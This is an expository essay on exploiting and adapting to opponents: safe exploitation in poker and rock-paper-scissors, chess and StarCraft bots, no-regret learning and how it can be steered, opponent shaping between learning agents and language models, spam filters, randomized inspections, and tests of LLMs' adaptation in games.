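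Both rules avoided the overfitting, even with P set to 1. A third rule, which trusted the model up to the limit after a single observation, still overfitted, so the invented calls were only part of the problem. With just 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the first rule gained very little, but it added very little risk when P was below 1. It could also make some use of hands that the opponent had played against itself.

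### Staking only what the opponent has given away

A player who accepts a possible loss of 1/3 a game could lose it in every game. One remedy is to change the stake as the match goes on. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, give the player an allowance, which is the most that its next strategy may lose on average. After each game,

new allowance = old allowance + expected result − value of the game + bonus.

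The expected result is what the player's strategy earns on average against the move the opponent actually made. The bonus shrinks over time. In rock-paper-scissors it starts at 1, then falls to 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Suppose the player uses the initial allowance of 1 to always play paper, and the opponent plays scissors. The allowance falls to 1 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/2. The player may now choose rock 1/4 of the time and paper 3/4, which can lose at most 1/2. If the opponent plays rock, the expected result is 3/4 and the allowance rises to 1/2 + 3/4 + 1/3, or about 1.58. The player can therefore exploit more after succeeding, and has to move back toward equal mixing after failing.

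The total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of the bonuses, which is about 7.5 points over 1,000 games. McCracken and Bowling added this rule to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition and entered each one in 50 tournaments. Fifteen scored significantly more than before and none significantly less. The weakest, Peterbot, went from −19,674 points to 101. The champion, Iocaine Powder, hardly changed, going from 4,123 points to 4,116. RussRocker4's average loss to Iocaine Powder fell from 519 points a match to 14, and it kept its wins against weak programs.

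The rule gives up some winnings to protect against losses, and it occasionally gave up more than expected. Knucklehead's average win over Peterbot fell from 803 points to 279, perhaps because Peterbot responded differently to slight changes in Knucklehead's play. A standard method that switches between a program's own choice and random play helped the weak programs too, but it significantly reduced the scores of five strong ones, including Iocaine Powder.

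Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, object that McCracken and Bowling proved their rule safe only for an endless match. In a finite match, the player can still lose the bonuses, which it did not win from the opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, removed this flaw. They had earlier conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but then disproved it.

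The argument for safe exploitation depends on the opponent making a "gift", which means playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player can then win more than the value of the game while still playing safely, and can later risk the surplus to exploit the opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because rock, paper and scissors all earn 0 against a player who mixes them equally. Even an opponent who always plays rock loses nothing to that player. Without McCracken and Bowling's bonus, the allowance would stay at zero and the player would have to mix equally forever. An opponent can therefore be easy to exploit even when there is no safe way to do it.

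Adding a bad option changes this. Suppose either player may also skip a turn, which loses 1/3 if the other player doesn't skip. Equal mixing among rock, paper and scissors is still an equilibrium strategy, and it now wins 1/3 whenever the opponent skips. After one skip, the player has a surplus of 1/3 and can risk it by playing rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3 in the next game. If the opponent answers with paper or scissors, the surplus is gone and the player returns to equal mixing. If the opponent plays rock, the player's expected gain of 2/3 raises the surplus to 1, which is enough to risk playing paper with certainty. The surplus, which always equals the player's total expected winnings above the value of the game, never falls below zero.

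The player needs to count expected winnings rather than actual ones. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally wins the first game a third of the time by luck. If the player treats that win as a surplus and then always plays paper against an opponent who has switched to scissors, the player's expected total over the two games is −1/3.

Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed several ways to use the surplus. For example, the player can risk whatever has accumulated so far in each new game, or wait until the surplus covers the full risk of a best response. In the game with skips, a player using the first method would start exploiting after one skip, and a player using the second would start after three. Waiting means playing an equilibrium strategy for longer, but it then allows the full gain.

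Their guarantee requires the player to know the value of the game and an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for full no-limit hold'em. The player must also work out what the opponent gave away, which is harder in poker if the opponent folds and never shows its cards. Jeary and Turrini relax the requirement for an exact equilibrium by measuring surplus from the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy. A program that could already lose 20 chips per 1,000 hands can then exploit opponents without increasing that worst-case loss, but it isn't guaranteed to break even.

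### Choosing among whole StarCraft bots

The same reasoning applies when a "move" is the choice of a complete program. Tavares (2018), in *Strategic Reasoning in Complex Zero-Sum Computer Games*, reports an experiment in which each player picks a StarCraft bot to play a match on its behalf. To measure the bots, he ran 100 matches between each pair on one map, with their learning switched off. He left out two bots that beat the rest and one that lost to everybody. The table gives the row bot's win rate minus its loss rate:

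| | Xelnaga | CruzBot | NUSBot | AIUR | Skynet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xelnaga | – | −0.48 | +0.72 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| CruzBot | +0.48 | – | +0.60 | +0.34 | −0.68 |
| NUSBot | −0.72 | −0.60 | – | +0.48 | +0.94 |
| AIUR | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.48 | – | +0.58 |
| Skynet | −0.46 | +0.68 | −0.94 | −0.58 | – |

Xelnaga beats Skynet, Skynet beats CruzBot and CruzBot beats Xelnaga. The equilibrium strategy uses only these three bots, choosing Xelnaga 42% of the time, Skynet 30% and CruzBot 28%. In a cycle of three, each bot's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Xelnaga gets the largest share because Skynet beats CruzBot by the widest margin.

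This game has gifts, which are choices that lose on average against the equilibrium strategy. Picking NUSBot against that strategy scores −0.19 on average, and picking AIUR scores −0.12. But a player who always picks Skynet breaks even against it, although an opponent could beat Skynet almost every time by picking NUSBot.

Tavares then ran tournaments among 12 ways of choosing a bot, with 1,000 matches per pairing, repeated 30 times. One method always played the equilibrium strategy. Another, reply-matrix, looked up the best answer to the opponent's previous choice. A third played the equilibrium strategy 60% of the time and otherwise answered the opponent's most frequent choice. They won these percentages of their matches:

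| Opponents | Equilibrium | Reply-matrix | 60/40 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the same bot | 50% | 87% | 65% |
| Tend to repeat their choices | 49% | 65% | 51% |
| Have theoretical guarantees | 50% | 49% | 50% |

Reply-matrix had the best overall score, 62%, and lost almost nothing against the careful methods. But this doesn't show it was safe, because none of its opponents tried to predict its replies. An opponent who did could alternate between Skynet and Xelnaga. Reply-matrix would keep answering the opponent's previous choice, so it would play NUSBot, its reply to Skynet, against Xelnaga, and CruzBot, its reply to Xelnaga, against Skynet. According to the table, the opponent would win about 85% of the matches.

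In a second tournament, the bots could learn from their matches, and the table went out of date. Reply-matrix's score fell from 62% to 24%. It kept answering Skynet with NUSBot, but Skynet had learned to beat NUSBot, so its win rate against the player who always picked Skynet dropped from 94% to 32%. The equilibrium strategy's score fell from 50% to 41% because it was an equilibrium only for the old table. The six methods that updated their choices from results scored between 61% and 65%. The best of them, minimax-Q, kept revising its own table and recalculating the equilibrium.

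Even an up-to-date table would protect a player only against the bots listed in it. As Tavares noted, an opponent may find a way to exploit the chosen bot during the match.

Tavares also entered a bot called MegaBot in real tournaments. It chose among Skynet, Xelnaga and NUSBot, usually picking the one with the best record against the current opponent. Tavares (2017) reports in *Algorithm Selection in Zero-Sum Computer Games* that MegaBot came seventh of 16 in one 2016 competition and ninth of 22 in another, ahead of all three bots it chose from. It could not do better because none of the three could beat the strongest entrants.

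### Checking the risk before playing

Recent work has focused on the poker methods' two weaknesses, unreliable models and games too large to analyze completely. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, showed that existing ways of modeling an opponent may never arrive at its true strategy, even if that strategy never changes and the number of games is unlimited. So more data alone won't always make exploitation safer.

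Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that earlier methods for large games assumed that even an opponent with known flaws would play soundly beyond the search's depth limit. If the opponent folds too often in the last betting round and the search stops before that round, the program can't plan to use that mistake. Their method adapts to errors beyond the limit while staying robust against opponents who play well.

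*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes a method whose safety doesn't depend on the opponent model. The program starts from an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in broad types of situation. It puts a confidence interval around the frequency of each action and acts only when the whole interval is more than ten percentage points away from equilibrium play. Suppose an equilibrium strategy would raise 30% of the time, and the interval for this opponent runs from 45% to 75%. The program then models the opponent as raising 15 percentage points too often, the smallest excess consistent with the interval.

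The program next computes data-biased responses at different levels of trust in its model of the opponent. Before it plays one, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. If the model is wrong, the program may miss gains, but its expected loss stays within the limit, even against an opponent who knows its strategy.

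In tests against 24 flawed opponents in the miniature poker game Leduc hold'em, this method gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for strong evidence and then switched to a full best response. Over 800 hands, the waiting method never switched against any of the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many situations. A third method, which responded fully to its partial model without waiting, lost 0.66 chips a hand against one of these opponents.

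The researchers also tried choosing at random between an equilibrium strategy and a best response to the same model. A perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips a hand from this mixture, compared with 0.15 from the checked strategies. At moderate trust, the compromise again kept much of the gain with little of the risk. Against one opponent with many small errors, a trust level of 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

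This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's in that the program may risk its budget on every hand, whether or not the opponent has made any gifts. At 0.15 chips a hand, a perfect opponent could win 120 chips over 800 hands. In return, the program can start exploiting the opponent without waiting for gifts. The exact check also requires a game small enough to search completely. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, short matches often ended before the program had enough evidence to act.

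Hidden cards slow the collection of evidence further, because a player who folds doesn't show them. A program can play in ways that bring more hands to a showdown, but that may cost money too. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) therefore requires the same guaranteed minimum result from every strategy the program uses, whether the strategy is meant to exploit the opponent or only to gather information.

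## What happens when both sides learn?

In 1996, Chris Whittington ran long automatic matches between MChess and his own program, Chess System Tal, with learning switched on in both. He described them in the newsgroup thread that Schröder had started about MChess's opening book. MChess would play an obscure line such as the Urusov Gambit and win. Chess System Tal changed its book after each loss and eventually found a way out of the line. MChess kept playing it, so Chess System Tal won five or six games in a row, until MChess found an improvement or, more often, stopped playing that opening.

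Whittington called this an arms race and thought nobody could prepare an opening book for a series of games played this way. He gave no match scores, but a simple calculation is consistent with his account. Suppose that whenever a program changes its line, it wins every game until the other program changes too. If one program changes after a single loss and the other only after five, the first wins five of every six games.

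In the same thread, Hyatt described a match in which only one side learned. Crafty had no book learning yet, and its opponent, WChess, kept returning to the lines that had won. Hyatt thought only Crafty's huge, partly random book kept it in the match.

Learning quickly has a disadvantage, though. If a program changes what it plays after one loss, an opponent can influence it by winning or losing a single game.

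### Misleading a learner

A program can learn the wrong lesson without anyone intending it. Hyatt worried that a program that often beat weak players might rate 1.e4, 2.Bc4 and 3.Qf3 as good moves. This early queen attack beats beginners quickly but achieves little against anyone who knows how to defend, so he made Crafty's book learning take the opponent's rating into account.

Peter McKone, another contributor to the thread, suggested that a programmer could plant bad moves in the commercial version's opening book, let MChess's makers find them and prepare against them, and then remove them before a tournament. MChess's makers would have spent their time on positions that never arose. McKone offered this as an amusing idea. The planted moves would also have lowered the program's own rating, because the SSDF tested the commercial versions.

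Before the 2018 AIIDE StarCraft competition, Jay Scott revised how his bot Steamhammer learns, partly to mislead opponents that were learning its patterns. Steamhammer used 21 openings in 91 recorded games against MetaBot, which was also learning, and won 57% of the games. Nobody ran the old version against the same opponents, so it is hard to tell how much the change helped.

Steamhammer's results against two other opponents from that tournament suggest that unpredictability is useful but not essential. Microwave kept switching plans, and Steamhammer won only 23% of their games. Steamhammer did almost as badly against LastOrder, winning 26%, even though LastOrder played predictably and did not learn during the tournament. LastOrder had trained extensively beforehand and seemed able to handle whatever Steamhammer tried.

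The opposite happened to an old version of the bot Arrakhammer. Its programmer had given it a fixed opening to exploit Steamhammer, which couldn't learn at the time. By 2018 Steamhammer could learn, and it exploited the fixed opening, winning 75% of 52 games with one fast attack.

### Being taught and exploited

An opponent that knows how a program learns can exploit the program as well as confuse it. Consider a hypothetical bot with two openings, A and B. Opening A wins 90% of games against an expansion and 10% against a defensive plan, while B wins 40% against either. The bot starts with A and then always plays whichever opening has won the most games.

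The opponent expands for 20 games and lets A win 18 of them. It then defends for the other 80, and A wins only eight. But B has no wins on record, so the bot never switches. The bot finishes with 26 wins out of 100, while playing only B would have won 40.

In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) describe how an opponent can play one way for several hands to trick a poker program into exploiting that play, then exploit the program's response. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, call this the problem of being "taught and exploited" and credit Sandholm with the name.

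The bot in the example would do better if it compared the shares of games won with A and B. Suppose it knows from earlier matches that B wins 40%. After about 33 games against the defensive plan, A's win rate falls from 90% to 40%, and the bot switches to B. It wins about 40 games in all, as many as if it had played B throughout, so the opponent gains nothing from learning the defensive plan.

However, better record-keeping doesn't help a bot whose next move the opponent can calculate. One of the rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues studied always throws whatever beats its opponent's most frequent throw. If the opponent has thrown rock most often, the program throws paper. An opponent that knows this rule can throw scissors until scissors becomes its own most frequent throw. The program then changes to rock, and the opponent changes to paper. An opponent that also knows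 how the program breaks ties can win every time.

### Guessing what the other side will guess

Several entrants in the old rock-paper-scissors competitions kept a set of strategies and used whichever was earning the most. One of them, Phasenbott, came second in the first competition. In the study by Lanctot and colleagues, it averaged 232 points per 1,000-throw match but lost 112 points to its most difficult opponent. Peterbot chose its strategy the same way, and a neural network trained on its games predicted its next throw correctly 94% of the time.

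Even unfamiliar learners were fairly predictable. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network on games among 30 of the programs, then tested it on games among the other 13. It predicted 55.7% of their throws correctly, while random guessing would get a third right.

Iocaine Powder dealt with this by allowing for the possibility that its opponent was predicting it. Suppose it predicts that the opponent will throw rock. Paper beats rock, but an opponent that predicts paper will throw scissors, so Iocaine Powder should throw rock. If the opponent predicts rock, it will throw paper, and Iocaine Powder should throw scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so each prediction gives three possible answers. Iocaine Powder gets three more by predicting its own next throw, as the opponent might, and working out how to answer an opponent that acts on that prediction.

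Iocaine Powder does this for many different predictions and then uses whichever strategy would have scored most so far. This is still a version of "play what has won most", but its strategies include answers to an opponent that is trying to outguess it. They also include random throwing, which limits its losses when nothing else works. It averaged 255 points a match, and no program in the field beat it by more than about 5 points on average.

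The competitors in these contests also learned between tournaments. According to ICGA's page *Roshambo*, Iocaine Powder won the first competition in September 1999 but came third in the second, in July 2000. Greenberg won that one by extending Iocaine Powder's method with more predictors.

### Learning with a guarantee

Iocaine Powder's safety depends on having the right strategies in its collection, whereas no-regret learning has a mathematical guarantee against every opponent, including one that knows the learning rule.

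Regret compares a player's results with those of the best single choice in hindsight:

regret = score of the best single opening against the opponent's actual play − the player's own score.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls a learning rule no-regret if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of games, whatever the opponent does. The average regret per game therefore shrinks toward zero.

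In a zero-sum game, a learner that does almost as well as the best single strategy in hindsight is protected from being taught and exploited. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategies to compare are playing rock, paper or scissors for the whole match. Against any throw, one of the three wins, one loses and one ties, so their totals add up to zero and at least one total must be zero or higher. A learner that does almost as well as the best of the three therefore can't lose much on average, however cleverly the opponent tries to teach it. In any two-player zero-sum game, the best single strategy in hindsight earns at least the value of the game.

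The best-known no-regret rule, Hedge, gives every opening a weight and chooses openings at random in proportion to their weights. After each game, it multiplies the weight of every opening that would have won by a fixed factor. With 10 openings and 1,000 games, a suitable factor is about 1.145. An opening that would have won ten more games than another is then about 3.9 times as likely to be chosen. Hedge therefore favors openings with better records, but gradually enough that an opponent can't be sure of its next choice while two openings have similar records.

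If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, Hedge's expected regret with N openings and T games is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

For 10 openings and 1,000 games, this is about 34 points, or 3.4 per 100 games.

When both players use such a rule, their average play also approaches equilibrium. The total exploitability of their two average strategies can't exceed the sum of their average regrets. If both use Hedge for 1,000 games, that total is at most 6.8 points per 100 games. The players may still keep changing their favorite choices, as Chess System Tal and MChess did, because the result concerns only their averages over the whole series.

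### What is the guarantee worth in a real match?

Hedge requires the score that every opening would have earned in each game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can work out the score of every possible throw from the opponent's throw, but a chess or StarCraft program gets only the result of the opening it played.

Exp3 adapts Hedge to this situation. When it plays an opening, it divides the result by the chance it had of choosing that opening. For instance, if it had a 5% chance of choosing an opening that won, it records 20 wins. The other 95% of the time it would have recorded nothing, so the estimate is correct on average. But a record made up of occasional 20s and many zeros is very noisy, and Exp3 needs far more games to learn from it. A standard bound on its expected regret is

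2√(e − 1) × √(TN ln N),

where e is about 2.718. With 10 openings, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| Games | Hedge: largest shortfall per 100 games | Exp3: largest shortfall per 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 | No useful limit |
| 200 | 7.6 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 4 |

Suppose the best opening would have won 60% of 1,000 games. Hedge is then guaranteed to win at least 56.6% on average, while Exp3 is guaranteed only 20%. A StarCraft bot plays at most about 200 games against each rival, so Exp3's guarantee is almost useless to it. Exp3 would need about 63,000 games to guarantee a result within 5 percentage points of the best opening's win rate, compared with 461 for Hedge.

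These are worst-case limits, and the actual shortfall is usually smaller. A later analysis of Exp3 lowers the limit over 1,000 games from 40 points per 100 games to about 21. That is still too weak to be much use to a bot with 100 games to play. UCB1, the rule from the StarCraft experiments, learns faster when each opening has a fixed win rate, but an opponent that is also learning changes those rates. UCB1 also chooses without randomness, so an opponent that knows its records can predict its choices.

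Even a perfect guarantee of no regret wouldn't make a learner good at exploitation. One program in the rock-paper-scissors collection throws rock, paper and scissors in a fixed rotation. Always throwing the same thing earns nothing against it, so a learner could have no regret and still earn nothing, while a player that recognized the rotation would win every time. In practice, a learner can be both fairly safe and fairly successful. The best regret-based learner that Lanctot and colleagues tested averaged 165 points a match and lost about 16 to its most difficult opponent, though Greenberg did better on both measures.

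### Steering a no-regret learner

In a zero-sum game, the limit on a learner's losses also limits its opponent's winnings. In other games, the opponent can gain without the learner losing, so the same limit does not cap the opponent's winnings.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much a player can gain by knowing that its opponent learns this way. Their benchmark is what economists call the Stackelberg value, the amount the player could earn by announcing a strategy and sticking to it while the opponent gave its best response. Under mild assumptions, the player can always get at least this much from a no-regret learner. If the learner has more than two choices, the player can sometimes get more.

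Here is a small game in which that happens. A leader chooses up or down, and a learner chooses left, middle or right. Each cell shows what the learner earns, then what the leader earns.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The leader wants to play down while the learner plays right. But if the leader always plays down, the learner will choose middle. If the leader announces a mixture, it has to play up at least half the time to stop the learner from preferring middle, and then it earns at most 0 on average.

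Suppose the learner always plays whichever choice would have earned most so far. The leader plays up for 500 games, during which the learner plays left. The totals are then 50 for left, −500 for middle and 0 for right. The leader plays down for the next 500 games. After 50 of them, left has fallen to 0, and it soon drops below right. Middle is now the best answer, but it is still 450 points behind because it did so badly in the first half. The learner therefore plays right for the remaining 450 games, and the leader earns 900 points.

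The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single choice would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 points if it had played middle whenever it played right.

Hedge and Exp3 behave much like this learner over a long series. Researchers call such rules mean-based, because they rarely play a choice whose average result so far is clearly worse than another's. Deng and colleagues proved that a learner can avoid giving up more than the Stackelberg value by meeting a stricter standard called no swap regret. Under this standard, the learner would have gained little by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. The learner in the example fails this test, because it would have gained 450 points by playing middle every time it played right.

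Auctions are a more practical case. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a buyer half the time and $4 the other half. A seller who sets a fixed price can earn at most $5 a round on average, by charging $10 and selling half the time. But *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a seller can get close to the item's full average value, here $7, from a buyer that uses a mean-based rule. The seller offers good deals on certain bids at first and then makes those bids expensive. The buyer is slow to abandon them because they did well in the past. Braverman and colleagues also found a different no-regret rule that keeps the seller's revenue close to the fixed-price maximum of $5.

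*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best way to steer a mean-based learner is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. A leader may still find a profitable plan without finding the best one.

The learner can also take precautions. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* considers a learner that accepts limited regret to counter an opponent that is probing how it learns. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) propose a learner that adapts to several types of opponent but watches for signs of exploitation. When it finds them, it switches to a strategy meant to enforce a fair outcome and remove the opponent's reason to exploit it.

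### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means training a program to influence what its opponents learn. Most research on it uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if they both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. In a simple version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. If both cooperate, each earns 2 points per game, and if both defect, each earns 0.

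An ordinary learner treats its opponent's strategy as fixed. It finds that it scores one point less by cooperating, so it cooperates less. When two such learners meet, they usually both end up defecting.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which a program adjusts its strategy to maximize what it will earn after the opponent's next learning step. Suppose the program cooperates with probability a after the opponent has cooperated, and with probability b after the opponent has defected. By cooperating, the opponent loses 1 point now and gains, on average, 3 × (a − b) points in the next game. If a exceeds b by more than 1/3, the opponent will learn to cooperate, which earns the LOLA program 3 points a game. The program can therefore earn more by raising a and keeping b low. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA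 programs learn tit-for-tat, which means they usually cooperate after the opponent cooperates and defect after it defects.

LOLA has to assume how its opponent learns, and it assumes an ordinary learner. That assumption is wrong when two LOLA programs play each other. Each acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt itself, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behavior.

A program that can shape a learner may also use that ability to take an unfair share, which game theorists call extortion. In the simple game, it could set a to 0.4 and b to 0. An opponent that always defects then earns nothing, while one that always cooperates earns 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 points a game. A learner will therefore come to cooperate, and the program will earn 3 − 0.4 = 2.6.

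Later work needs fewer assumptions about the opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) was the first study of shaping between language models. It turned one of two learning models into a shaper and found that the shaper could influence the other model's learning through their interaction alone.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed how extortion can lead to cooperation. They trained neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a simple program, which had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The network wasn't told which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves. The networks came to cooperate with each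 other under two different training methods.

To find out why, the researchers separated the process into three stages:

1. They trained a network against only the simple programs. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and move toward the best response.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, taking advantage of the way it adapted.
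3. They took two networks that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during their games, and further training strengthened this change until they mostly cooperated.

The payoffs in the simple game may explain why extortion can end this way. An extorter gives its opponent a reason to cooperate, so when two extorters meet, each can gain by cooperating more. If both end up cooperating every time, they earn 2 points a game each, which is less than the 2.6 from successful extortion but much more than the 0 they would get if both defected. Chess System Tal and MChess could not both gain this way, because chess is a zero-sum game.

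Cooperation also depended on how the networks trained. When Weis and colleagues trained them only against other learning networks, they ended up defecting. They also defected when the researchers kept the varied opponents but told each network at the start whom it was facing. Knowing this, the networks had no need to learn to adapt during a game, and adapting was how they had pushed each other toward cooperation.

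## How far do these results apply to adversaries outside games?

Exploitation in games depended on favorable conditions. Players met the same opponent many times, learned the result as soon as a game ended, and lost only one game when an experiment failed. Their targets also had to stay the same for long enough, and MChess's rivals changed when their next versions came out. The Go adversary could also practice on a private copy of KataGo.

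Adversaries outside games usually have some of these advantages and lack others.

### Spam and fraud filters

Email spam resembles the games quite closely. A spammer can send millions of messages and loses almost nothing when one is blocked, and the same filter may protect many people.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The filter gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam than in ordinary mail and negative if it is less common. It blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. The sender knows the scores and looks for the changes that will get the message through with the least effort, but doesn't make them if they would take more effort than the message is worth.

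In an invented example, a filter treats any message scoring above 0 as spam, and a spam message scores 5. The sender adds three harmless words worth −2 each, lowering the score to −1. A filter designed for this tactic can identify, for each incoming message, which spam messages the sender would have turned into exactly that one, and add up their probabilities. A message at −1 is suspicious if removing any one of its harmless words would put it back above 0, because a sender who adds as few words as possible would have stopped there.

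The researchers tested both filters on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages from a mailing list:

| What the sender could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totaling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

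With 20 extra words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter. The second filter missed about as much spam as the ordinary one had before the sender adapted, and it blocked at most one legitimate message. This is close to a best case, though, because the filter was given the changes the sender could make, and the sender made exactly the ones it predicted. In the example, a sender who added a fourth harmless word would no longer fit the prediction.

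When both sides kept adapting, they never reached a stable state. The words the sender added became common in spam, so the retrained filter no longer treated them as harmless. The sender then stopped using them, so they became rare in spam and the next filter treated them as harmless again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as Chess System Tal and MChess took turns winning.

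In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that a real sender doesn't know the filter perfectly. They studied how a sender could learn enough about a filter to get past it, and found efficient methods for filters that add up scores in this way. How well this works in practice depends on feedback. According to the news site 150sec, early spammers worked largely blind because they couldn't reliably tell which messages had arrived. A sender who can test messages on the same filter is in a much better position, closer to that of a programmer who bought a rival chess program.

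Fraudsters get quicker feedback than game engines, since a shop accepts or refuses a card payment at once. But a refusal may lead the bank to block the card, so failure has worse consequences for them.

*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) reports that spam filters tend to perform worse as spammers change tactics, and that retraining them on newly labeled messages is expensive. Its method combines several filters to detect when performance may be slipping, and retrains only then. This evidence is old, but recent tests of defenses for AI agents, described below, show the same problem.

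### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Suppose a market vendor earns 10 from a day's illegal sales and pays a fine of 60 if an inspector comes that day. The inspector can manage about one visit per five-day week. If the visit is always on Tuesday, the vendor hides the goods on Tuesdays and earns 40 a week from the other four days. If the inspector instead decides at random each morning, with a one-in-five chance of a visit, the number of visits is the same on average, but the expected fine is 12 a day and selling no longer pays.

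The inspector has to decide again each day whether to visit. If the inspector instead chose one random day each week, the vendor would be safe after that visit until the following Monday.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) tested unpredictable inspections in a large randomized trial in Chile, where vendors were selling illegal fish. Vendors could hide the fish from inspectors, so the researchers used mystery shoppers to track sales. Inspections on an unpredictable schedule reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones did.

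The researchers also tried more frequent visits, to stop vendors from moving their sales to other days or nearby markets, but this backfired. *Slippery Fish*, their Cato Institute summary of the trial, reports that frequent visits seem to have helped vendors learn the inspectors' routine sooner, and the vendors responded by hiding and freezing more fish. In a later version of their paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report that vendors adopted these defenses over time in the way a model of learning predicts.

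Frequent visits can help the vendor learn a fixed inspection schedule sooner, though no number of visits will help if their timing is random. If inspectors chose among five weekdays at random, three visits would all fall on the same weekday only one time in 25, so three Tuesday visits are good evidence of a fixed schedule. A vendor visited every week has this evidence within about three weeks, compared with about three months for one visited monthly.

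### Do language models adapt to a particular opponent?

Companies now use language models as agents that negotiate or make other decisions for their users. A model that wins often may play well against everyone, so a test of adaptation has to separate general skill from adaptation to a particular opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors is useful for studying learned exploitation because no throw is better than another in general, so a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's play to win consistently. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play 300-round games against 15 simple programs, then compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs.

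Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against programs with fixed patterns. They found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. A fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on. None of the players could exploit the program with the most complex fixed pattern. They generally did worse against programs built to predict their moves, even though those programs followed rules that a player could have learned to beat.

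The researchers then searched for short computer programs that reproduced each player's choices. The program for human play counted how often the opponent had made each throw. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the opponent's previous throw. Neither program allowed for an opponent that was predicting the player in return, although Iocaine Powder had allowed for this in 1999.

An opponent that keeps learning is harder to predict. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play a repeated game of hide-and-seek against programs, with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round by choosing the same place as the hider; otherwise the hider wins. The researchers could directly read each program's beliefs about its opponent's next move.

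GPT-5.4 was better at using a model of its opponent than at building one. When the researchers gave it the opponent's actual beliefs, it chose the best action in 96% of 54 test decisions, up from 67%. When they asked it to work out and report those beliefs itself, its predictions did not reliably improve.

Training a model to play the game can also produce narrow skills. One model, trained by rewarding successful actions, averaged 38 out of a possible 50 points as seeker against a program that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. It averaged only 1 point against a program designed to model how its opponent learns, and −9 against GPT-5.4.

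Poker scores are harder to interpret. In the *Game Arena* tournament, ten models played each other in blocks of 100 hands. They could read the full history of the block, including cards the opponent had folded, so they had plenty of information to adapt to. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine rivals. Grok 4 had one against only three, but came third in total winnings because it beat those three by large margins. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

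Grok 4 may have learned GPT-5 mini's habits during their matches, or its usual style may have suited that opponent. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first, and lost to seven of its nine rivals. Playing the same deals with the history hidden would show how much of Grok 4's success came from adaptation. Some other tests measure only general strength. *GENSTRAT* (2026), for example, uses single deals without memory and notes that this leaves little room to adapt.

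In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models that were given information about what their negotiating partner wanted did not reliably get better deals, even though they understood it accurately and early in their reasoning. They often offered the partner something it valued without asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. The study covered single negotiations, and *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) points out that most attempts to improve negotiating models also aim at doing better in one negotiation rather than adapting to the same partner over several.

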